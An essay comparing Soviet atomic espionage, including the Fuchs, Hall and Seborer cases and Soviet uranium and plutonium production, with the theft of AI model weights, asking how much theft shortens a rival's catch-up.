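# Soviet atomic espionage and AI model-weight theft: how much stealing speeds a rival's catch-up

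## What an atomic bomb and an AI model each take to copy

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States. Soviet spies had obtained an American design from Los Alamos, the wartime weapons laboratory in New Mexico, and Soviet engineers copied it. People who write about artificial intelligence have taken up this history because an advanced AI model is physically a very large file, which a rival state might steal. In both cases, the question is how much sooner theft lets a rival catch up.

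How much a theft sped up a rival's catch-up is a narrower question than whether the theft helped. A rival can make real use of what it stole and still finish no sooner, if the work was held up by something that could not be stolen.

People compared AI to the atomic bomb before they worried about stolen models. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. An early one is Grace's 2015 study of Leo Szilard, the physicist who tried to get colleagues to keep fission research secret before any bomb existed. The first long treatment of spying seems to be a 2021 essay on nuclear espionage and AI governance by a fellow of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The author sorts what the spies took by how abstract it was, from bomb designs down to factory plans, and asks which of these has a counterpart in AI.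 In 2022, Ord described how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. The theft of a model is a turning point in *AI 2027*, a widely read fictional forecast from 2025.

### What a bomb needs

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. When a neutron hits a heavy nucleus, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Very few substances can sustain this chain reaction, and the two that matter here are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, called fissile material. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. The smallest amount that sustains the reaction is called the critical mass.

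Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way chemically, so a factory has to separate the two by a tiny difference in weight. Plutonium-239 hardly exists in nature. A reactor produces it by exposing uranium-238 to neutrons, and a chemical plant then extracts it from the dangerously radioactive used fuel. This extraction is easier than separating uranium by weight, but a state must first build the reactor, which requires many tonnes of very pure uranium, plus graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons.

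All this took most of the effort. The Manhattan Project spent about $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945, and Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, set out where it went:

| Site or item | Purpose | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Separating uranium-235 | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Special materials | Mostly raw uranium | $103 million | 5% |
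| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing the bombs | $74 million | 4% |
| Everything else | Research, overhead, heavy water | $134 million | 7% |

About 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to plants for fissile material. One uranium plant at Oak Ridge, K-25, cost nearly seven times as much as Los Alamos. Money is only a rough guide to time, since a cheap task can still be the last to finish. Nearly three quarters of the total went to building things rather than operating them, so the cost of a single bomb is hard to state. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives an average of $5 billion per device, in what appear to be 1996 prices, but that spreads the cost of the factories over the first few bombs. Another bomb from the same plants would have cost far less, though according to Wellerstein it is hard to work out how much less because nobody really kept track.

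Wellerstein explains the German failure the same way. German physicists were wrong about some things and behind on others, but their understanding was not too far off. Germany never turned that understanding into an industrial programme.

With the material in hand, the designer has to bring it together faster than it blows itself apart. Once the chain reaction starts, the metal heats up, turns to gas and expands, and the reaction stops with most of the fuel unused. There were two solutions in 1945:

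- The gun design fires one piece of uranium-235 down a barrel into another. Neither is a critical mass alone; together they are. This was the Hiroshima bomb. It is simple, but it uses a lot of uranium, and it fails with plutonium, because plutonium from a reactor gives off stray neutrons that set off the reaction before the pieces have properly met.
- The implosion design surrounds a plutonium core with shaped explosives that squeeze it from all sides. This was the Nagasaki bomb. The critical mass falls with the square of the density (critical mass ∝ 1/density²), so a core squeezed to twice its density needs a quarter as much material. The price is precision: the explosives have to go off almost simultaneously, and the squeeze has to be even.

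Implosion saved so much material that after its first test, on 16 July 1945, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, suggested reworking the uranium from the gun bomb into several implosion bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, refused because he wanted the gun bomb delivered as soon as possible.

A bomb programme also needs physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers who can make a new kind of plant run. Much of their knowledge is tacit, meaning they learned it by doing and would struggle to write it down. The US government's official account of the project, published in August 1945, covered the physics, which was not very secret, and left out the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering know-how. The Soviet Union already had some expertise of its own. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes a strong pre-war school of nuclear physics,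 with Europe's first cyclotron (a particle accelerator) in Leningrad and several physicists who had trained at Cambridge under Ernest Rutherford.

### What an AI model needs

Building a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its day) takes four main ingredients. The first is compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The second is data for the model to learn from, such as text, images, computer code and records of tasks. The third is algorithmic secrets, the developer's unpublished methods for training and running models. The fourth is skilled staff, who know, often tacitly, which experiments are worth trying and how to recognise when a training run is starting to go wrong.

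The model itself is a long sequence of arithmetic containing a huge quantity of adjustable numbers, the weights. At the start they are random. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The training software compares this with the token that actually came next, computes an error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

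new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in that weight)

The software does this over trillions of tokens. Developers then usually train the model further by trial and error. The model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a test, and the software strengthens whatever tended to produce good scores. When training ends, the weights no longer change, and the developer saves them.

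Running the model is a separate activity that leaves the weights unchanged. A user's text passes through the same arithmetic, and the model produces an answer one token at a time.

The two differ enormously in how much compute they take. Engineers use a rule of thumb for a model with N weights trained on D tokens: training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, and running takes about 2 × N operations per token. Divide one by the other and N drops out. Training costs as much arithmetic as running the finished model for 3 × D tokens. Take an invented model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training data. Training it takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which would be enough to have it read or write 60 trillion tokens. (The rule leaves out the trial-and-error stage and all the failed experiments beforehand, and it needs adjusting for the many models that use only part of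 their weights on each token.)

At one byte per weight, that same model fits in a terabyte, about the capacity of a portable hard drive. Running it still requires enough chips to hold the weights in memory and do the arithmetic, and running thousands of copies at once requires many more. The file also doesn't include the training software or the training data.

Several writers whom Hatz reviews compare chips to fissile material, as a physical input with few suppliers that a government might control. Sastry and colleagues, who are among them, also point out two limits of the comparison. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect than uranium, and the spread of a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

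### What a spy can take

It helps to separate four kinds of stolen thing, since they leave the thief with very different amounts of work.

A thief can memorize an idea, such as compressing plutonium with explosives instead of firing it down a barrel, or an unpublished trick that makes AI training cheaper. The thief then knows where to look but still has to work out all the details.

A blueprint specifies details such as dimensions, materials and the order of steps. Soviet intelligence obtained one for the American plutonium bomb. The equivalent for an AI model would be the training software with all its settings, along with the recipe for selecting and mixing the data. A rival with a blueprint can skip much of the design work but still has to do everything involved in building the bomb or training the model.

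A sample gives the thief a small amount of the real material to measure and to check their own work against. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, passed Soviet intelligence 162 micrograms of uranium-235, far too little for a bomb but of interest to a laboratory. The nearest equivalent in AI is a collection of a model's answers. A rival can gather these by asking the model questions, then use them to train its own model. This method, called distillation, does not require access to the weights.

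Someone who steals a finished, working copy can use it without having to build one. For nuclear weapons, that copy would be an actual bomb, which Soviet spies never delivered. For AI, it is the model's weights. A stolen bomb would also have exploded only once, whereas the holder of stolen weights can duplicate the file easily and run as many copies as the available chips allow.

Real thefts mix these categories. Plans for a uranium plant are a blueprint of the factory rather than the weapon. Anyone with a model's weights can study them for ideas as well as run them.

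### Time saved, critical path and lead

The time a rival saves by stealing is the difference between when it reached a goal and when it would have reached it without stealing. A state that finishes in June 2030 and would otherwise have finished in June 2031 has saved a year. The later date is hypothetical, so it can only be estimated. Hatz notes Ord's general point that nuclear history offers no direct counterfactuals.

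The critical path is the chain of tasks that sets a project's finishing date. If the plutonium takes four years and the design takes two, a spy who delivers the design a year early has not brought the bomb any closer. For a simple project in which a state makes its material and designs its weapon at the same time, and then puts them together:

finishing time = the longer of (material, design) + assembly

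Suppose producing the material takes 48 months, designing the bomb takes 30 months over the same period, and assembly then takes 3. The bomb is ready after 51 months. Stolen drawings that cut the design work from 30 months to 12 save no time, because the material still takes 48. Stolen advice that cuts the material from 48 months to 40 saves eight months. If the advice cut it to 20, the saving would be only 18 months, because the design would still take 30. In real projects the two tasks are less separate, since designers may need some plutonium before they can settle the design, and a state that gets its drawings early can move its physicists to the reactor.

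Lead is how many months the rival's best model trails the leader's best. If one company reaches a given level of ability in January and its rival reaches it in September, the lead is eight months. The same measure works for bombs. The American test was in July 1945 and the Soviet test in August 1949, so the lead was a little over 49 months. Lead and time saved need separate names because lead doesn't measure how long the gap would have been without spies. The two can also diverge after a theft. A rival that steals the world's best model immediately cuts the lead to zero, but it falls behind again when the leader finishes the next model, unless the rival can now train a successor just as fast.

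### The Soviet project, 1942 to 1949

Reports of British work on a uranium bomb reached Moscow from London in September 1941, three months after the German invasion. Stalin suspected the reports were disinformation meant to draw resources away from the war. The main dates after that, most of them from Shamberg, are listed below.

- **March 1942.** The security ministry under Lavrenti Beria prepares a letter to Stalin on the British research. The physicist Georgi Flerov, who has noticed that Western journals no longer print anything about fission, also writes to Stalin that year.
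- **27 November 1942.** The State Defence Committee orders the mining of uranium ore. The target for the first mine, in Tajikistan, is four tons of uranium salts a year.
- **11 February 1943.** The committee founds the atomic project. Igor Kurchatov, aged 40, becomes its scientific director and head of a new institute in Moscow, Laboratory No. 2.
- **April 1944.** Laboratory No. 2 has 74 employees, of whom 25 are scientists.
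- **20 August 1945.** Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signs a decree that puts a Special Committee under Beria in charge, with first call on people, materials and money.
- **1946.** The government sets up a weapons design bureau, KB-11, in a town that soon disappears from the maps. Its chief designer, Yuli Khariton, writes the specification for a bomb built like "Fat Man", the American plutonium bomb, according to the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*. At the end of the year Kurchatov's experimental reactor in Moscow sustains a chain reaction.
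- **Spring 1947.** The laboratories of KB-11 begin work.
- **February 1948.** A new government plan concedes that KB-11 has missed its deadlines for the main components, and sets 1 March 1949 for the plutonium bomb. In the middle of the year the first reactor for producing plutonium in quantity starts up in the Urals.
- **29 August 1949.** The bomb explodes at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan with the force of about 22,000 tons of TNT, six months after the date in the revised plan.

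## The stolen plutonium bomb design

The bomb that exploded at Semipalatinsk had a plutonium core squeezed by implosion, and Soviet physicists had learned of both ideas from stolen reports. The GRU (military intelligence) and the foreign arm of Beria's security ministry, later known as the KGB, collected those reports. Their agents in the Manhattan Project passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to historians who worked from notes on KGB files. Other agents reported from Britain and Canada.

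Soviet authorities gave their own scientists all the credit for the bomb. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service later admitted that the scientists had used stolen information, as The Moscow Times reported in *Ex KGB*. There is now evidence from both sides. In 1995 the United States released the Venona cables, coded Soviet messages from 1940 to 1948 that American codebreakers had deciphered. The notebooks of Alexander Vassiliev, a journalist who had been in the KGB, became public in 2009 and contain more than a thousand pages of extracts and summaries from its files. Klaus Fuchs, the most important of the spies, confessed in January 1950 and then told a British official in some detail what he had handed over. Russia published the atomic project's own papers in twelve books between 1998 and 2010. Zhang (2023), in *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples*, uses these papers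 to trace what intelligence arrived and when.

### The British reports and Kurchatov's assessments

In the summer of 1941 the MAUD Committee, a group of British physicists, concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. Between July and early October, Soviet officers sent Moscow the main points of the British findings. According to Zhang, they reported estimates of the critical mass and explosive power, a method for separating uranium-235, and a decision to start work on a British uranium plant immediately. The GRU added that Canada was planning industrial production and that Germany had begun research.

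Little happened for a year. A KGB officer proposed having leading physicists check the reports, but Beria worried about causing trouble with Britain and dropped the idea. He took the reports seriously only after Fuchs warned of the American project at the end of 1941. Beria's ministry drafted a letter to Stalin in March 1942, but it was not sent until 6 October. In May 1942, the GRU began asking the Academy of Sciences whether foreign work on a bomb could be real. The Academy had not seen the reports, which might have changed its view. It replied that it had no information on foreign nuclear physics and thought a military use during the war unlikely.

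Still, the intelligence reports turned the Kremlin towards a bomb, as Högselius and Klüppelberg argue in *Bomb Geographies*. On 28 September 1942 the State Defence Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) quotes the order. On 27 November, Kurchatov came to Moscow, received the intelligence files and wrote his first analysis of them. The British findings had been in Moscow for more than a year by then, but no nuclear physicist had assessed them before him.

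Kurchatov concluded that the Soviet Union was behind Britain and America in every part of uranium research. In March 1943 he wrote longer assessments for Mikhail Pervukhin, the deputy head of government responsible for the project. He wrote that the stolen material was of "enormous, invaluable importance for our state and science" (quoted in Chernyshev, 2025). By mid-1943 he was praising 237 documents on plutonium and enriched uranium, according to *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*.

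One surprise in the files concerned uranium-235. Soviet physicists had been working on centrifuges, which separate the two kinds of uranium by spinning them. The British preferred diffusion, in which uranium gas passes through a membrane with tiny holes and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster. Kurchatov wrote that his physicists and chemists had not expected this, because they had thought diffusion practically useless for heavy elements. The remark comes from a 14-page memorandum that Russian intelligence handed over in October 2025. TASS's *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (2025) quotes it without a date, but it matches what Zhang reports from the assessments of early 1943. By that summer Kurchatov considered diffusion the most promising method. (Centrifuges did work in the end: Soviet engineers developed them successfully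 after the war.)

Plutonium mattered more for the first bomb. From late 1942 the reports described it as a new element, number 94, made from uranium-238, which Soviet physicists had thought useless for a weapon. In March 1943 Kurchatov explained to Pervukhin how plutonium forms. If it behaved like uranium-235, a bomb could be made without separating the two kinds of uranium. The KGB collected further details at Kurchatov's request in April, and he checked the stolen figures with his own calculations. By July, reports based on British and American work agreed that plutonium would work in a bomb. Kurchatov included a plutonium bomb in a list of six reactors and bombs that he considered technically feasible.

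Kurchatov regularly read the incoming intelligence, worked out what was missing and told the intelligence services what to look for, such as American results on the chemistry of uranium compounds. His requests made the spies much more useful than if they had simply sent whatever they came across. But his project was still smaller than the American one, and he pleaded for more support in a letter to Beria.

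His choice was not final in 1943, and Laboratory No. 2 kept working on both materials. In Zhang's account, the deciding factor was later intelligence that the American plutonium bomb was much more powerful than the uranium bomb for the same weight. The shortage of good uranium ore also favored plutonium. From 1945, reports on separating uranium became rarer because the Soviet project was prioritizing plutonium.

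### Why a plutonium bomb needed implosion

Nobody had noticed in 1943 that plutonium emits too many stray neutrons to be used in a gun design. These neutrons come mainly from plutonium-240, whose nuclei often split on their own. Plutonium-240 forms in the reactor when some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron.

In mid-1944, Los Alamos unexpectedly found that a gun would bring reactor-made plutonium together too slowly for a bomb. American physicists had to drop their planned plutonium gun and concentrate on implosion, which is much faster. Soviet physicists were also studying the gun method, and Zhang finds that they first heard of implosion from intelligence. They could presumably have discovered the gun's problem themselves, but the clearest evidence of it is in plutonium from a reactor, and the first Soviet reactor did not run until the end of 1946. The stolen reports gave them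 reason to abandon the gun before they had any such plutonium to measure.

Knowing that implosion was the answer still left a hard engineering problem. The reports from Los Alamos helped with several parts of it:

- **The explosives.** An explosion normally spreads outwards from the point where it starts, but the core needs a shock wave that closes in evenly from all sides. Los Alamos used explosive lenses, shaped blocks of faster and slower explosive that bend the shock wave roughly as a glass lens bends light.
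- **The initiator.** A small neutron source in the middle of the core has to start the chain reaction when the core is most compressed. Too early or too late, and much of the plutonium goes to waste. Fuchs was one of the main inventors of the American initiator, and he described it to his Soviet contacts.
- **The core.** Fuchs supplied the critical masses of plutonium and uranium-235, which had taken the Americans considerable time to settle. He also passed on how they kept plutonium metal stable. Pure plutonium changes its crystal structure, and so its volume, as its temperature changes. The Americans prevented this by mixing in a little gallium.
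- **The dimensions.** Fuchs provided a sketch of the bomb and its components with the important measurements marked. A design office could start from an arrangement that was known to work instead of having to compare many that might.

The stolen design was a blueprint, but it did not supply the Soviet project with people who had cast explosive lenses or handled plutonium. Vyacheslav Trubnikov, a Russian intelligence official, told The Moscow Times that nobody could copy an atomic bomb just by looking at one. He was defending the reputation of Soviet physicists, but he was right about the engineering.

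### Fuchs and Hall

Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. In 1941 he joined the British bomb project as an assistant to the physicist Rudolf Peierls, and soon afterwards he contacted the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. His courier for most of his time in Britain was Ursula Kuczynski, a German communist and GRU major. He moved to New York with Peierls in late 1943 to work on diffusion for the Americans, and the KGB took him over from the GRU. Harry Gold, a chemist from Philadelphia, became his courier there in early 1944.

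In August 1944 Fuchs joined the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where he worked mainly on implosion. He attended technical meetings across the laboratory and knew something about the work of every major part of it (Carr, 2020, *Oscar Seborer*). He had also helped design the controls of the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, so he was one of very few senior researchers who understood both the weapon and one way of making the material for it.

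Besides the design, Fuchs told the Soviets roughly how fast the Americans were producing plutonium and uranium-235 and how much each bomb used. Moscow could estimate the American stockpile from these figures. In June 1945 he reported that the United States would test a bomb in July. He returned to Britain in the summer of 1946, became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, and went on meeting a Soviet officer until early 1949. In those years he passed on results from the 1948 American tests and some early ideas for a hydrogen bomb.

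Most of this list comes from what Fuchs told Michael Perrin, the British official who took down the technical part of his confession. Fuchs was a good source on what he gave the Soviets but a much weaker one on how they used it, because nobody had told him. Other sources support the main points. In a cable of 10 April 1945, which the Venona codebreakers deciphered, Moscow discussed data from Fuchs on separating uranium with magnets. After the Cold War, Khariton, the Soviet bomb's chief designer, wrote that the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs. According to Carr, Khariton also thought Fuchs should have a medal.

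Theodore Hall was the youngest physicist at Los Alamos, hired from Harvard at 18. In October 1944, on leave in New York for his nineteenth birthday, he looked for someone who could connect him with the Soviet Union. He gave a report on the laboratory, its scientists and the basic science of the bomb to a journalist who worked for the KGB, though Hall did not know this at first. At the time, Hall was doing experiments on implosion. Over the following months he supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and several processes for purifying plutonium. A cable from New York to Moscow on 26 May 1945 also includes information from him on separating uranium.

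For decades hardly anyone outside the intelligence services knew about Hall. American codebreakers found his name in a Soviet cable in January 1950, and FBI agents questioned him in March 1951. The Justice Department never charged him because, according to the FBI, the cable was the only evidence and using it in court would have revealed that the United States had broken the code. In 1998, a year before he died, Hall said in a television interview that he had wanted to break the American monopoly.

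He may well have got the implosion design to Moscow before Fuchs did. If so, Fuchs's fuller account would have been particularly valuable as confirmation, because the Soviets feared a trick.

### The smaller deliveries and the Seborer puzzle

David Greenglass, a machinist in the explosives division at Los Alamos, knew the shapes of the explosive charges and how the laboratory cast them. He gave the Soviets a piece of the plutonium bomb's triggering mechanism. Russell McNutt provided plans of the Oak Ridge plant, and an agent whom historians have not identified sent data on plutonium. Alan Nunn May reported on the Canadian reactor project at Chalk River and handed over the tiny uranium sample in August 1945. Some accounts describe the sample as uranium-235, but Zhang identifies it as uranium-233, an artificial isotope that can also sustain a chain reaction. Soviet scientists were interested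 in uranium-233 at the time, and Moscow had heard of it two years earlier without learning its properties or how to make it.

In the early 1990s, memoirs by KGB officers described another spy at Los Alamos, codenamed Perseus. Klehr and Haynes (2019) conclude in *Project SOLO and the Seborers* that Perseus never existed, and that Soviet and Russian intelligence invented the character to protect Hall, who was still alive and not yet exposed. But they found a real fourth spy, Oscar Seborer.

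Oscar Seborer was an electrical engineering student from New York who joined the Army in 1942. The Army sent him to Oak Ridge and then, in December 1944, to Los Alamos. The evidence against him starts with Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who worked for Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York. In 1955 Needleman asked Jack Childs, a fellow communist who was secretly an FBI informant, to help him find out what had happened to Seborer and his brother Stuart, who had vanished in Europe. Needleman wrote on a piece of paper that Seborer had given the Soviets "the formula for the 'A' bomb", showed it to Childs, and burned it.

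That would be weak evidence on its own, but Vassiliev's notebooks support it with details that few people could match by chance. They include a 1947 KGB message about a group of agents, three of them brothers, organised by someone at Amtorg. One brother, codenamed Godsend, had been at Los Alamos and supplied information on the bomb. Moscow believed he was now at a university and wanted to know whether he could return to the laboratory. Seborer applied for a civilian job at Los Alamos in May 1947, withdrew the application a month later and started a degree at the University of Michigan that September.

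What Seborer stole is unknown. Klehr and Haynes can say only that he provided something. According to the KGB message, the group had hardly been used for espionage, which is hard to reconcile with Needleman's boast or with the brothers' later belief that the United States would execute them if they returned. Seborer may have been supplying the GRU before the KGB took over the group in 1945. The evidence for this is circumstantial. Needleman knew people in GRU networks, and in 1944 the FBI secretly searched the New York flat of a GRU officer, Arthur Adams, and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge, where Seborer was then stationed. The notes could also have come from George Koval, another GRU agent. Vassiliev worked from KGB files, so he might never have seen records of deliveries to the GRU.

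The New York Times suggested in January 2020 that Seborer probably knew more than the other three Los Alamos spies and had played a crucial role in the Soviet copy. Carr, a historian at the laboratory, checked the laboratory's personnel records and disagrees. Seborer was a technician in a group that developed the firing circuit, the electronics that set off all the detonators at the same moment. He also helped with measurements for the first test, and after the war he moved to the division that assembled the bombs. In these jobs he could have learned a good deal about the circuit and something about assembly. He would have known nothing about producing plutonium and probably little about the explosive lenses. Carr ranks the information Seborer could have taken roughly level with what Greenglass could have taken, and far below what Fuchs gave.

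Carr infers all this from Seborer's job, so it indicates the most he probably knew but does not show what he passed on. It still seems a reasonable guide. Seborer died in Moscow in 2015. As of 2019, the FBI had released its files on him only up to 1956, apart from fragments in the records of other cases.

### Few readers and a lot of checking

Very few people in the Soviet project knew that it was using information from spies. Kurchatov could show the documents to his deputies only with Pervukhin's permission, and each deputy saw the papers for his own field. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* names a handful of leading scientists who were well informed about Western progress, including Khariton, who worked on the bomb, Isaak Kikoin and Lev Artsimovich, who worked on separating uranium, and Andrei Bochvar, who worked on metals. Most of the others used results from the reports without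 knowing their source.

Secrecy protected the agents, but it also prevented most scientists from knowingly evaluating the stolen figures. Kurchatov therefore had to assign the same problems as ordinary research and compare the answers with the intelligence. In early 1944, his laboratory calculated that a bomb would probably need only a few kilograms of nuclear explosive, which agreed with the intelligence. When details of American work on separating uranium with magnets arrived in April 1945, the laboratory could test them immediately because it was already running a similar programme.

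The checking was necessary because some of the reports were wrong. In January 1943 Moscow received a report that the United States had built a diffusion plant producing a kilogram of uranium-235 a day. A year later Fuchs told Gold that the Americans hoped to have diffusion working by July 1945, and that even this was optimistic. Before the first American test, Soviet intelligence expected an explosion equal to 5,000 tons of TNT. Zhang writes that three months after the test, the agents' figure was 10,000 tons. Chernyshev gives 21,000 tons for the Nagasaki bomb, which had the same design.

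The stolen reports could contain honest mistakes, or false information that the Americans or British had planted to mislead the Soviet project. Stalin had suspected a similar deception in 1941, and Beria did not entirely trust either his agents or his own scientists. He checked the reports and the scientists' work against each other.

That is why a second account of the implosion design was so valuable. Fuchs and Hall do not seem to have known about each other, and they used different couriers. Fuchs was an established theorist with the British team who had been recruited in England, while Hall was a teenager who approached the Soviets in New York uninvited. To plant a false design, American counterintelligence would have had to control both men and keep their technical stories consistent for months. Fuchs guessed from his contacts' questions that Moscow had other sources inside the project,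 but he did not know who they were.

Two spies had independently described the same design, but their agreement could not rule out an error made at Los Alamos, because both would have copied it. Soviet scientists knew the design worked only after the Americans tested the bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped another on Nagasaki on 9 August.

### Copying the American bomb first

After putting Beria in charge of the project in August 1945, Stalin wanted it to follow the American route as closely as possible because he thought that route was the fastest and most reliable. By then the official American account of the Manhattan Project had also been published, and it outlined that route. Khariton applied the same policy to the bomb itself in his 1946 specification.

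The people running the project had their own reasons to accept copying the design, since they believed, with some justification, that a failed first test could cost them their lives. A new design might have been lighter or more efficient, but if it failed, nobody could have been sure whether the fault lay in the idea, the calculations or the manufacture. With a copy of a bomb that had already worked, they could at least rule out the idea.

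In 1948 another intelligence report gave the sizes and structural data of several American bomb types, along with calculations of their efficiency and of the risk that they would go off too early. The security ministry thought the report could greatly shorten design work and preliminary testing. Kurchatov also rated it highly and agreed that his people should study these variants, but he believed that a design he was proposing was more efficient. The Soviet Union still tested the American design first, and in October 1951 it tested a bomb that combined plutonium with uranium-235.

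Chernyshev, who works at the weapons centre that grew out of Khariton's design bureau, writes that intelligence mattered most before 1945, and the Soviet Union's own work from 1946 to 1949. That is about right for the flow of new ideas, but slightly less so for the bomb design, because the most detailed descriptions came in 1945 and the engineers spent the next four years working from them. They had to make every part themselves and test the assembly without its plutonium. At the beginning of 1948, when the drawings were well advanced, the reactor that would produce the plutonium had not yet started up.

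## Uranium, reactors and plutonium: the work espionage could not replace

The American design called for about six kilograms of plutonium. Shamberg puts the first Soviet plant's yield at roughly 100 grams of plutonium per tonne of uranium, so one bomb required the plutonium from about 60 tonnes. The production reactor needed about 150 tonnes of uranium to run at all. Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tonnes of uranium oxide in May 1945, according to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000).

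Kurchatov wanted 200 tonnes of pure uranium metal, more than spies could have smuggled out of America. He needed 50 tonnes for an experimental reactor and 150 for the production reactor. According to Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, he had begun with 700 grams of powder left over from before the war.

### Physics and radiochemistry before the war

The Soviet Union was much better supplied with scientists than with uranium. In 1939 and 1940 Khariton and the theorist Yakov Zeldovich calculated when a chain reaction would run in slightly enriched uranium mixed with graphite or heavy hydrogen, and when it would explode. They estimated the critical mass for a bomb at ten kilograms in a 1941 paper that was never published because of the German invasion. The historian David Holloway explains in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* that they had started from a published paper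 by Peierls, which also led the British to conclude that a bomb needed only kilograms of uranium.

The chemists had relevant experience too. In 1922 Vitali Khlopin's group at the Radium Institute in what is now St Petersburg extracted the first radium from domestic ore. Uranium ore contains only minute amounts of radium, so the group had to separate a trace of it from a great mass of other material. Getting plutonium out of used reactor fuel is a similar problem with far more radiation, and Khlopin's institute developed the process for it after the war. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, traces the project's roots to a radium mine discovered in Central Asia at the end of the nineteenth century and to the scientists who ran Soviet prospecting.

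Western governments could have learned much of this from Russian journals. Two RAND Corporation researchers, Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish, later reconstructed the early Soviet work mostly from those in the Library of Congress, according to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*.

The Soviet Union had no uranium industry because nobody had needed one. In 1940 the Academy of Sciences set up a Uranium Commission, which proposed a programme of prospecting, mining and research on separating uranium, but the war stopped the work within a year.

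### Where the uranium came from

Soviet uranium mining went badly during the war. In April 1945 the mines of Central Asia had 565 workers, including the builders, and no roads. Donkeys carried the ore along mountain paths, 75 to 100 kilograms at a time. In 1943 a Soviet purchasing agent ordered uranium from the United States. Oleynikov writes that Groves approved a shipment of about 300 kilograms because a refusal might have revealed the American project and because he hoped to follow the uranium to the Soviet laboratory.

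The defeat of Germany solved the immediate shortage of uranium. In May 1945 Beria's ministry sent a search party to Berlin that included Khariton and Kikoin, dressed as security colonels. They knew that Germany held large amounts of uranium, some of it from the Belgian Congo. One group found nearly 100 tonnes of fairly pure uranium oxide at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, in a factory that American bombers had badly damaged. Khariton and Kikoin followed company records to Neustadt, but the Soviet zone had about ten towns of that name, and they searched the others before reaching the right one. There they found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in barrels in a tannery warehouse.

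Estimates of the captured stock range from 100 to 300 tonnes. Shamberg gives the lower figure, which seems to cover only one of the finds. In 1946 Kurchatov reported a total of 300 tonnes of uranium oxide and other compounds. Uranium oxide is about 85% uranium by weight, so this could have yielded around 250 tonnes of metal, before losses. The first loads of the two reactors totalled just under 200 tonnes.

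Khariton said that, in Kurchatov's view, the German uranium had saved a year. Oleynikov applies this to the whole atomic project, whereas Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that it was a year in building the first experimental reactor. The narrower version is easier to believe, because new mines were catching up quickly. Shamberg's figures show how quickly:

| Year | Ore processed in Central Asia (tonnes) | Uranium from that ore (tonnes) | Uranium from Eastern Europe (tonnes) |
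|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 176,600 | 66 | 209 |
| 1948 | 251,400 | 136 | 447 |
| 1949 | 407,500 | 200 | 979 |
| 1950 | 588,400 | 258 | 1,623 |

Eastern Europe here means East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland, which had also supplied 60 tonnes in 1946. Medvedev treats the 66 tonnes from Central Asia in 1947 as concentrate containing only about 25 tonnes of metal. Either way, the mines had delivered roughly 300 tonnes by the end of 1947, more than both reactors needed for their first loads. Some of this would still have been unrefined in the spring of 1948, when workers were loading the production reactor. Without the German stock, that reactor would probably have started late, and its designers would have waited longer for results from the experimental one. A year seems the longest plausible delay to the bomb. The Red Army captured the German stock, so the time it saved should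 not be credited to spies.

The table also shows how much the project depended on occupied territory. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found very large deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains on the border between East Germany and Czechoslovakia. By Shamberg's count, Eastern Europe supplied more than six times as much uranium in 1950 as the Central Asian mines, although Medvedev writes that imports stopped being decisive that year.

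### The attempt to corner the ore

Groves had worked hard to keep uranium away from the Soviet Union. The United States and its allies controlled the mines of the Belgian Congo, South Africa and Canada. The bombing of the Oranienburg factory, which had made uranium metal for the German project, was his idea. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that American troops removed about 1,000 tonnes of uranium oxide from a part of Germany about to pass to the Soviets. In December 1945 Groves claimed that the United States controlled 90% of the world's uranium and thorium.

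Groves thought the American monopoly on the bomb might last as long as twenty years, and he was relying heavily on this control of the ore. Other American officials relied more on the weakness of Soviet industry. According to *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, they thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build the plants. When Stalin appointed the director of the Central Asian mines, he told the man that the Americans were counting on ten to fifteen years and that the Soviet Union had to have its bomb in five.

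The 90% figure covered only known deposits, and hardly anyone had looked for uranium before it became valuable. Groves was also thinking of high-grade ore. In 1949 the Central Asian plants processed about 2,000 tonnes of rock for each tonne of uranium. Mining such poor ore would have been very unprofitable for a business, but the Soviet government did not have to make a profit and could force people to dig.

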